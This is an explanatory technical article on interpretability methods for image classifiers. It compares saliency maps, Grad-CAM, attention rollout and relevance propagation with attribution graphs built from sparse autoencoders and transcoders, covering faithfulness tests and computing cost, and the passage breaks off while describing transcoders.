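# Attribution Graphs Compared with Saliency Maps, Grad-CAM and Attention Rollout for Explaining Vision Models

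## What is being explained, and what must an explanation get right?

Saliency maps, Grad-CAM and attention rollout are methods for explaining why an image-recognition model gave a particular output. Each produces a heatmap, laid over the original image, in which brighter regions count as more important to the output. Researchers developed attribution graphs, a newer kind of explanation, for language models and adapted them to vision models in 2025 and 2026. An attribution graph presents the model's computation as a network of visual properties, such as a colour or a face, that influence one another and finally the output. People use both kinds of explanation to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence, for example whether a medical classifier responds to signs of disease or to a marker that one hospital places in its X-rays.

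### From pixels to a class score

A colour photograph of a dog, 224 pixels high and 224 wide, is stored as a grid of about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. An image classifier turns these numbers into one raw score per class, called a logit. A fixed formula then converts the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer.

A convolutional network, the standard design for most of the 2010s, slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, over the image. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products and, in most designs, sets negative sums to zero. The results of one filter form a channel, a map of where that filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these channels, and the last layer combines what it receives into logits.

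In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined this process in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. They found detectors for edges and curves in the early layers. In later layers, a dog-head detector drew on detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Some of this structure was visible in the weights. Where a simple curve detector fed a more complex one through a 5-by-5 filter, the strong positive weights lay along a curve. Because each filter covers a small neighbourhood, a value in a channel still corresponds to one region of the photograph, though that region grows with depth.

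A vision transformer handles the same photograph differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the design, which treats pieces of an image much as a language model treats words. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the dog photograph becomes a grid of 196 patches. The model flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector for the patch's position. The result is a vector called a token. The model also adds one extra token, the class token, which belongs to no patch. In the Base version all 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers, each of which performs two steps:

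$$h' = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(h)) + h, \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h')) + h'$$

Here $h$ stands for the token vectors and LN for a normalization that rescales each of them. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes weights that sum to one across all 197 tokens, then collects information from the tokens in those proportions. It does this in 12 parallel copies, called attention heads, each with its own learned parameters. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a two-layer network with 3,072 neurons that processes each token separately.

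Both steps add their result to the existing vectors instead of overwriting them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes it as a "communication channel" that every module reads from and writes to. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final state of the class token into logits. The class token starts with no information about the picture, so any information about the dog in the logits must have reached it through attention.

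In a vision transformer, any token can draw on any other from the first layer onwards. This matters for explanation because, by the middle of the network, the token at a dog's ear may also carry information about grass at the far edge of the picture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that only the MLPs in a vision transformer are local, whereas a convolutional network has locality built into every layer.

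### Neurons with several meanings

Working out what each neuron responds to is an obvious way to explain such a network, but it succeeds for only some neurons. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visual property in common that would explain the response. Vision transformers have such neurons too. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows one in CLIP, OpenAI's model trained to match pictures with captions, that responds to objects ranging from cellphones to rulers. Neurons with one clear meaning and neurons with several often occur in the same layer, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and in InceptionV1 those with several become more common in deeper layers.

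Neurons with several meanings make the connections between them hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can examine these one at a time.

The most common explanation for this is superposition. A layer's activations can be treated as a vector with one axis per neuron, and a visual property as a direction in that space, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. In superposition, the network represents more properties than the space has dimensions, so their directions overlap. For example, a single number can encode "fur" as positive values and "wheel" as negative values, so that $h = \text{fur} - \text{wheel}$. Taking $\max(h, 0)$ recovers fur and $\max(-h, 0)$ recovers wheel, except when both are present and partly cancel, which happens less often the rarer they are. Shi, Li and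 colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that this kind of decoder recovers two sparse properties almost perfectly, whereas a purely linear decoder leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained.

They also caution that superposition is only one possible cause of neurons having several meanings. This can also happen when the underlying directions do not overlap but are not lined up with the neurons. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

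Whatever the cause, the remedy that most researchers now use is to look for the directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few such directions, called features. In the widely used top-k version, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$$

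The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ compares the vector, minus a learned offset $b$, with a list of directions that often has many times more entries than the vector. The top-k step keeps the $k$ largest matches and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ then rebuilds the original vector by adding up one vector per surviving feature, each scaled by its activation in $z$. Training minimizes the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. For the patch at the dog's ear, the active features might be brown fur, a floppy outline and a blurred background. People assign these names after looking at the images and patches on which each feature is most active.

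There is decent evidence that features are easier to understand than neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trained autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and accepted those that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Raters, including 16 people from outside the field, did not know whether they were looking at a neuron or a feature, and they found the features more interpretable at every layer. Features in the middle layers, which represent things like the narrow space between two objects, were the hardest to interpret.

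*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar gap using an automatic score that is high when the images that activate a unit resemble one another. The best original CLIP neuron scored 0.01 at each of five points in the model. The best unit of a standard autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 0.73, even when the autoencoder had no more units than the layer it replaced. In a user study, the judgements of 71 people agreed with the score 79% of the time.

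However, a high score may not show that an autoencoder has learned much. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Also, a feature that is easy to describe may play no part in the model's decision.

### Where, what and how

A person who asks why a vision model answered "dog" may want to know where in the image the evidence lies, what property the model responded to there, or how that property led to the output. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, illustrate the difference between the first two questions with a photograph that a model classified as a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. A heatmap highlighted the bird's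 head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. It did not show whether the colour or the shape of these marks mattered, or how important they were compared with the feathers. Heatmaps for other birds also almost always highlighted the head or upper body.

When the researchers split the heatmap by channel and looked up example images for each channel, they found that the dotted texture of the plumage contributed most. They also took a step towards explaining "how" by tracing a channel for "animal on branch" in VGG-16, another convolutional network, back to lower-layer channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

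Heatmaps mainly show "where", since they give each region of the image a single importance score. A saliency map scores each pixel by how sensitive the logit is to small changes in it. Grad-CAM uses the channels of a late layer, usually in a convolutional network, to produce a coarser map for one chosen class. Attention rollout applies to transformers and traces the attention weights back through the layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the class token. All three work on an existing model without further training, which helps explain their popularity.

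Attribution graphs are meant to explain "what" and "how". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced them for language models. Each graph covers one input. Its nodes include the features active on that input, the output logits, and error nodes for what the features don't reproduce, and its edges measure how much one node contributes to another. The features typically come from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate the computation of an MLP layer. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma et al., 2026) applied the approach to CLIP and to DINO, a model trained on images without captions. For icons that stand for abstract ideas such as "angry", early layers had features for colours and simple shapes, followed by features for objects such as fire, and then the abstract concept. The language-model graphs often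 had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning, so a person must do a lot of grouping and naming before a graph explains anything.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and ablation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility (how convincing it is to people) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because if people already knew how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so one can always find an input on which it fails. The useful question is whether it is faithful enough for a given purpose.

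When the bright area of a heatmap covers an object, viewers tend to conclude that the model used the object, an error that *AttributionLab* (2023) identifies as confirmation bias. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built cases in which this conclusion is false. They pasted dogs and other objects into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, and trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, to name the scene. The objects did not improve its accuracy, which was 94.0% with them present and 95.5% without them.

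A further test used a dog whose pixels had been adjusted until adding it to a scene barely changed the model's scores. Several kinds of saliency map still highlighted the dog. Most of the methods tested gave the region much more importance with the dog than without it in over 80% of images; the exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. A viewer would have found the misleading maps sensible, because people expect a vision model to notice a dog.

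Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found a related problem in convolutional networks that tell cats from dogs. They added a translucent watermark either mostly to dog images, so that it helped the model classify them, or equally to both classes, so that it gave no help. Five attribution methods gave watermarked pixels roughly twice the average importance in both cases. Whether the watermark had been informative during training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in that importance. The study did not include Grad-CAM, the plain gradient or attention rollout, so its results may not apply to them.

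Attribution graphs are open to the same doubt for a different reason. They describe a substitute model built partly from features, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it can match the original's outputs on an input while using different mechanisms. Neatly named nodes may also make a graph more persuasive than is warranted.

The main way to check faithfulness is ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of the input or model to see what changes. For a heatmap, one can erase the brightest regions and measure how far the logit falls. But the erased pixels have to be replaced with something, and a photograph with a grey square in it may be unlike anything in the training data. The logit may then fall because the image is strange, even if the erased region was unimportant.

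For a feature, the ablation takes place inside the model. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, encode an activation vector into features, change one of them, decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error. Because the error goes back in, everything else in the vector stays as it was. Setting feature $i$ to zero gives

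$$x' = x - z_i d_i$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's activation and $d_i$ is its column of the decoder. The rest of the model then runs on $x'$, and the experimenter compares the two outputs. Zero is not always the natural choice. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* instead sets a removed feature to its median value across the dataset.

Stevens and colleagues contrast this with Grad-CAM, which they say yields a hypothesis but no natural way to test it. That seems too strong, since Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure as such a test. But erasing a bird's wing removes its colour, shape and texture together, whereas suppressing a feature for blue plumage can show whether the blue mattered, provided the feature represents only blue plumage.

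Researchers also use tests that do not involve removing anything. Randomization tests scramble the model's weights or training labels and check whether the explanation changes, as it should if it depends on what the model learned. Localization tests compare the highlighted region with the known position of an object. User studies measure whether seeing an explanation helps people predict what the model will do, although Jacovi and Goldberg warn that success in these studies does not prove an explanation is faithful. Other experiments check whether an explanation reveals a shortcut, either planted or already present, which is a cue that accompanies a class in the training data but is not part of it. Much of this work covers only heatmaps or only graphs, often on different models, so a good result for one is not by itself a reason to prefer it to the other.

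## How do saliency maps, Grad-CAM and attention rollout make a heatmap?

A classifier computes millions of intermediate numbers to turn a photograph into a logit. Each kind of heatmap uses a different subset of these numbers and leaves out part of the computation, which limits what the map can show.

### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier. Its logit for class $c$ is $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, so the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

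$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + w^\top (x - x_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the gradient, and for the dog photograph it has about 150,000 entries. Each entry is the rate at which the "dog" logit changes as one colour value changes. One backward pass computes them all by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the logit to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues then gave each pixel the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels.

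Taking the absolute value of the gradient discards the direction of the effect. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) explains that this often helps with photographs because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one can have gradients of opposite sign, although both are evidence for "ball". The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in the standard dataset.

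A more serious limitation is that a gradient describes only small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a saliency map would mark the input as irrelevant, even though setting it to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Something similar can happen in a photograph of a dog if the snout already provides so much evidence that slight changes to it don't affect the output.

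One variant multiplies each gradient entry by the pixel value, giving $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this input-times-gradient score as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. In a linear model, the score equals the pixel's exact contribution. For the flat function above, the score is still zero, since two times zero is zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if the image format encodes black as zero, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted. Multiplying by the pixel values also makes maps look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from edges in the photograph.

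Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with the flat region by collecting gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, and runs in a straight line to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

For the one-input network with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, exactly the rise in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path comes within about 5% of the integral.

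Completeness fixes the total of the scores, but there is more than one reasonable way to divide it among the inputs. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. A competing method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The scores also depend on the baseline, and a black pixel gets a score of zero if the baseline is black.

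Saliency maps made from raw gradients also tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues moved a photograph a tiny distance towards another that looked identical to a human, and found that the gradient for a single pixel changed sharply along the way. They concluded that much of the speckle may be meaningless local variation, although they allow that the scattered pixels could really be important to the network. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of $n$ copies of the image, each with different random noise added:

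$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked well for Inception v3, a convolutional network, and using more than 50 noisy copies changed the maps little. The researchers chose these settings by looking at the resulting maps, which makes the maps more plausible but is weak evidence that they are more faithful.

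Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, produces some of the sharpest maps by changing the backward pass itself. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is itself negative:

$$R_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{1}[a > 0] \; \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{out}} > 0] \; R_{\text{out}}$$

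Here $a$ is the input to the ReLU, $R_{\text{out}}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the signal passed on towards the pixels. If $a = 3$ and the arriving signal is $-2$, ordinary backpropagation passes on $-2$ and guided backpropagation passes on 0. Repeating this at every layer removes paths on which a unit lowers the score, so the result is no longer a true gradient.

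### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, before it reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose this layer because its channels respond to fairly abstract things, such as parts of objects, and still record where in the image they occur. The fully connected layers that follow in many networks lose this spatial information.

The method has two steps. It first computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every value in every channel $A^k$, and averages these gradients over the channel's $Z$ positions. This gives one weight per channel. It then adds up the channels in proportion to their weights and sets negative totals to zero:

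$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

Suppose a layer has two channels on a 2-by-2 grid. One responds to a floppy ear at the top left with a value of 4, and the other responds to whiskers at the bottom right with a value of 2. If the mean gradients for "dog" are 0.5 and $-1$, then

$$0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - 1 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\;\mathrm{ReLU}\;}\; \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

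The map highlights the ear. The whiskers counted against "dog", but after the ReLU their position looks the same as an empty patch of wall. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted to show only evidence for the class, and because maps without it sometimes spread beyond the object.

Real grids are larger but still coarse. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions, so each covers a block of about 16 by 16 pixels in a standard image. Software interpolates between these positions to produce the heatmap's smooth blobs. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map and call the result Guided Grad-CAM.

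Averaging the gradients discards their locations, which can matter. In the example, the ear channel's mean gradient of 0.5 could come from a gradient of 2 at the top left and zeros elsewhere, in which case the logit is sensitive to the ear channel where the ear is. It could also come from a gradient of 2 at the bottom right, where the channel's value is 0. Grad-CAM returns the same map in both cases. HiResCAM, a later variant, instead multiplies each value by its own gradient, so it would score the top left 8 in the first case and 0 in the second.

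HiResCAM is easier to justify in theory than Grad-CAM, but it doesn't necessarily work better. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared the two on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, and Grad-CAM did better in tests that delete the highlighted patches.

Averaging the gradients loses nothing when the network itself averages each channel over all positions and computes the logits as weighted sums of those averages. The gradient is then the same at every position within a channel, and Grad-CAM matches an older method for such networks, class activation mapping, up to a constant factor. Selvaraju and colleagues developed Grad-CAM to apply the idea to other convolutional networks without changing or retraining them.

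### Grad-CAM on a vision transformer

A vision transformer has no convolutional channels after its first step, so researchers need a substitute. They commonly leave out the class token, arrange the 196 patch tokens in their original 14-by-14 grid, and treat each of the 768 entries in a token as a channel. The formula then works as before.

If the classifier uses only the class token, the patch tokens output by the last layer don't affect the logit, so their gradients are all zero. The gradients therefore have to be taken before the last attention step, where the patches can still affect the class token.

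Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, do this with a method related to both Grad-CAM and input times gradient. They take the tokens that enter the last attention layer and score token $i$ as

$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij} \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the token's $j$-th entry. This avoids averaging over the image. That is an advantage in a transformer, because the gradient that reaches a patch depends partly on how strongly the class token attends to it, and averaging removes this difference between patches. Brocki and colleagues also found that the method worked far better on tokens after normalization than before.

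Other researchers use the name Grad-CAM for a different calculation. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) apply Grad-CAM to the last layer's attention maps, with attention heads in place of channels. "Grad-CAM" results from two transformers may therefore not be comparable.

All these versions score tokens late in the model, after attention has mixed information from different patches, so a bright cell over the dog's ear may partly reflect the grass. This problem is less severe in convolutional networks. Brocki and colleagues say that their maps explain the last layer and the classifier, and may not explain the whole model.

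### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to account for this mixing by following it through every layer. Abnar and Zuidema developed it for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). They had noticed that attention weights in the higher layers were nearly uniform and revealed little about which words mattered.

For each layer, the method averages the attention matrices of all heads into a single matrix $W_\ell$. Row $i$ of this matrix lists the proportions in which token $i$ collects information from every token. The layer adds what it collects to what the token already held, so Abnar and Zuidema approximate its output as $V + W_\ell V = (W_\ell + I)V$, where $V$ stands for the tokens and $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving the sum makes each row add up to one again:

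$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{Rollout} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Multiplying the matrices gives each input patch a score, which is the sum of the weights of all paths from that patch to the class token. The weight of a path is the product of the proportions along it. The heatmap is the class token's row of the final product, without the entry for the class token itself.

Consider a model with two layers, a class token and two patches, P1 and P2. In layer 1, P2 attends only to P1. In layer 2, the class token attends only to P2. All other tokens attend to themselves. With the tokens in the order class token, P1, P2, the adjusted matrices are

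$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the top row of $A_2 A_1$ is $[0.5,\ 0.25,\ 0.25]$. After layer 1, the token at P2 is half P2 and half P1. The class token keeps half of itself and takes the other half from this mixture, so the heatmap shows both patches as equally bright. Someone who looked only at the last layer's attention would see P2 alone.

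Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" symbol and measured how much the prediction changed. The last layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout. They also compared both methods with gradients on a larger sentiment classifier, where the correlations were just 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. None of their experiments involved images, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout to visualize attention when they introduced the vision transformer later in 2020.

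Attention rollout is simple because it leaves out much of the model. It ignores the value vectors. When a token attends to P2, it receives P2's value vector, a learned transformation of P2, scaled by the attention weight. If that vector is close to zero, the token receives almost nothing from P2, however large the weight. Rollout also ignores the MLPs, which hold a large share of the model's parameters and can amplify or suppress what attention delivers. Finally, it assumes that every layer combines old and new information in equal parts, whatever their actual sizes.

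Some researchers see rollout's closeness to the attention mechanism as a strength. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes it as a closer readout of how a transformer routes information than gradient-based substitutes are. That is fair as a description of routing, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which relies on the method throughout, specifies that "information flow" refers only to what the rollout matrices encode, not to how the model's internal states change. Abnar and Zuidema themselves urge caution because they made many simplifying assumptions.

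### Class-specific maps

Attention rollout gives the same map for every class because its calculation doesn't use the logits. If a photograph contains both a cat and a dog, rollout can't show which parts of the image support each class.

Gradient methods start from one chosen logit, so their maps can differ between classes, but the differences are sometimes small. Selvaraju and colleagues show guided backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" that look nearly identical, whereas Grad-CAM highlights the cat for the first class and the dog for the second. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) observe the same lack of separation in integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They suggest that when a method propagates all the way to the pixels, the conspicuous parts of the image obscure the signal for the class.

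The obvious remedy for transformers is to combine attention with gradients. The 2021 method by Chefer and colleagues, often known as TransMM, keeps rollout's layer-by-layer structure but weights each attention value by its effect on the chosen logit:

$$\bar{A}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_h\big[ (\nabla A_\ell \odot A_\ell)^+ \big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_\ell R$$

Here $\nabla A_\ell$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer's attention values, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, the plus sign sets negative products to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. The relevance matrix $R$ starts as the identity, and the method updates it from the first layer to the last. As in rollout, the class token's row gives the heatmap.

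In the two-patch model, suppose the "dog" logit has a gradient of 0.5 for P2's attention to P1 in layer 1, a gradient of 1 for the class token's attention to P2 in layer 2, and zero elsewhere. After layer 1, P2's row in $R$ is $[0,\ 0.5,\ 1]$. Layer 2 adds this to the class token's row, which becomes $[1,\ 0.5,\ 1]$, so P2 scores twice as high as P1. If the layer 2 gradient is $-1$ for "cat", the method sets the negative product to zero, and both patches score zero. Rollout would give the two patches equal scores for both classes.

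The gradients pass through the value vectors and the MLPs, so these now influence the map, though only through the model's response to small changes. TransMM discards evidence against the class, as Grad-CAM does. It is also not reliably better than simpler methods. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found that it performed worse than Grad-CAM on EVA Large, a highly accurate vision transformer.

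Class-specific maps may also do well partly because they use class information. On the breast MRI model, Grad-CAM did better than rollout in deletion tests. When Poolpol and colleagues removed this advantage by averaging absolute-gradient versions of Grad-CAM's maps across the three classes, Grad-CAM did worse than rollout. A fair comparison between heatmaps therefore has to specify whether each method was given a class to explain.

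### Relevance propagation

TransMM simplifies the method that the same three researchers published in 2020, which builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP treats the logit as a quantity to divide among the inputs. Starting at the output, each unit passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$q_{j \to i} = w_{ji}\, x_j, \qquad R_j = \sum_i R_i \cdot \frac{q_{j \to i}}{\sum_k q_{k \to i}}$$

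Here $q_{j \to i}$ is what unit $j$ contributed to unit $i$ (its activation $x_j$ times the weight between them), and $R$ is relevance. For example, if a unit with a relevance of 8 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two inputs, those inputs get relevances of 6 and 2. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

The difference between LRP and a gradient depends on the network. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that in networks with only piecewise-linear operations, such as ReLU, the basic LRP rule gives the same result as input times gradient, provided the denominator includes the bias terms. Other versions of LRP give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function but receive different LRP scores, which they regard as a defect. Some dependence on the internal calculation may be reasonable, however, when the goal is to understand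 how a particular network reaches its answer.

Transformers cause two problems for LRP. First, the model adds vectors in the residual stream that can nearly cancel. If two entries being added are 101 and $-100$, their sum is 1, and LRP splits a relevance of 1 into 101 and $-100$. These parts are useless even though their total is correct, and they can grow further in each layer. Second, attention multiplies two computed quantities, the attention weights and the value vectors. LRP's basic rule assigns the full relevance to each, which doubles the total.

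Chefer and colleagues handle both by rescaling the two shares according to their absolute sizes. In the example, 101 and $-100$ become about 0.502 and 0.498, which are stable and add to 1. The method then multiplies each attention map's relevance by that map's gradient, averages the positive part over the heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies the results across layers, as in rollout. TransMM replaces the relevance with the plain attention weights, which makes it much easier to implement.

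Later work has continued to revise the propagation rules. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) describes a prominent example, AttnLRP, which has dedicated rules for matrix multiplication and other transformer operations that earlier versions did not handle.

A 2026 refinement, GradSkip, revisits two assumptions that many of these methods share: that all attention heads deserve equal weight, and that a fixed rule can separate what a layer adds from what it merely passes on. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, weight each head by a mixture of two scores. One measures how much gradient flows through the head, and the other how strongly its attention concentrates on a few tokens. For each layer they then estimate the share of relevance that belongs to the main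 path:

$$\beta_{\text{main}} = \frac{\sum |\nabla O_\ell \cdot O_\ell|}{\sum \big( |\nabla O_\ell \cdot O_\ell| + |\nabla O_\ell \cdot O_{\ell-1}| \big)}$$

$O_\ell$ is the layer's output, $O_{\ell-1}$ is its input, and the sums run over all entries of all patch tokens. The remaining share goes to the skip connection, which carries the input past the layer unchanged. This is more flexible than rollout's constant 0.5 but still a rough estimate, because a layer's output already contains its input, so a layer that changed nothing would receive a share of one half.

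### Computing cost

Most of these methods need one forward pass, which classifies the image, and at most one backward pass. Only SmoothGrad and integrated gradients repeat both passes many times.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Detail of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, input times gradient | 1 | 1 | Pixels |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1, with modified ReLUs | Pixels |
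| SmoothGrad | About 50 | About 50 | Pixels |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 | Pixels |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, partial | Grid of the chosen layer |
| Attention rollout | 1 | None | Patches |
| TransMM | 1 | 1 | Patches |
| Relevance propagation (Chefer and colleagues, 2020) | 1 | 1, plus a relevance pass | Patches |
| GradSkip | 1 | 1 | Patches |

These figures are for one image and one class. To explain another class, the gradient methods can reuse the forward pass but need a new backward pass. SmoothGrad needs one for every copy of the image, and integrated gradients needs one for every point on the path.

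Attention rollout itself adds negligible computation. For a 12-layer model with 197 tokens, computing the class token's row takes roughly half a million multiplications. But the software has to keep every attention matrix, which means storing about 5.6 million numbers per image if each layer has 12 heads.

Buratti and colleagues report that GradSkip takes 69.39 billion floating-point operations per explanation, which is similar to LRP and less than a fourteenth of what the best-performing existing methods needed in their comparison. Methods that mask parts of the image and rerun the model take a lot of computation because they need many forward passes.

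## How is an attribution graph built for a vision transformer?

Heatmap methods need only the trained vision model, but an attribution graph also needs features, which researchers obtain by training additional networks on the model's activations. They then combine these networks with the original model, simplify the combination for one image, and calculate how strongly each feature influences later ones. The vision versions keep some of the steps that Ameisen and colleagues developed for language models and change others.

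### Training transcoders

A sparse autoencoder lists the features present in an activation vector, but it does not show how the model computed them. Much of that computation happens in the MLPs, where the effect of one feature can depend on the others. For example, "green" might push an MLP neuron above zero only when "round" is also present. A transcoder approximates the MLP with a calculation that is easier to take apart. For an MLP input $x$, it computes

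$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimizes $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2$. The formulas are nearly the same as for a sparse autoencoder, but the target is the MLP's output instead of the input.

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly an input activates it, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. This shows how much each feature contributed to the output.

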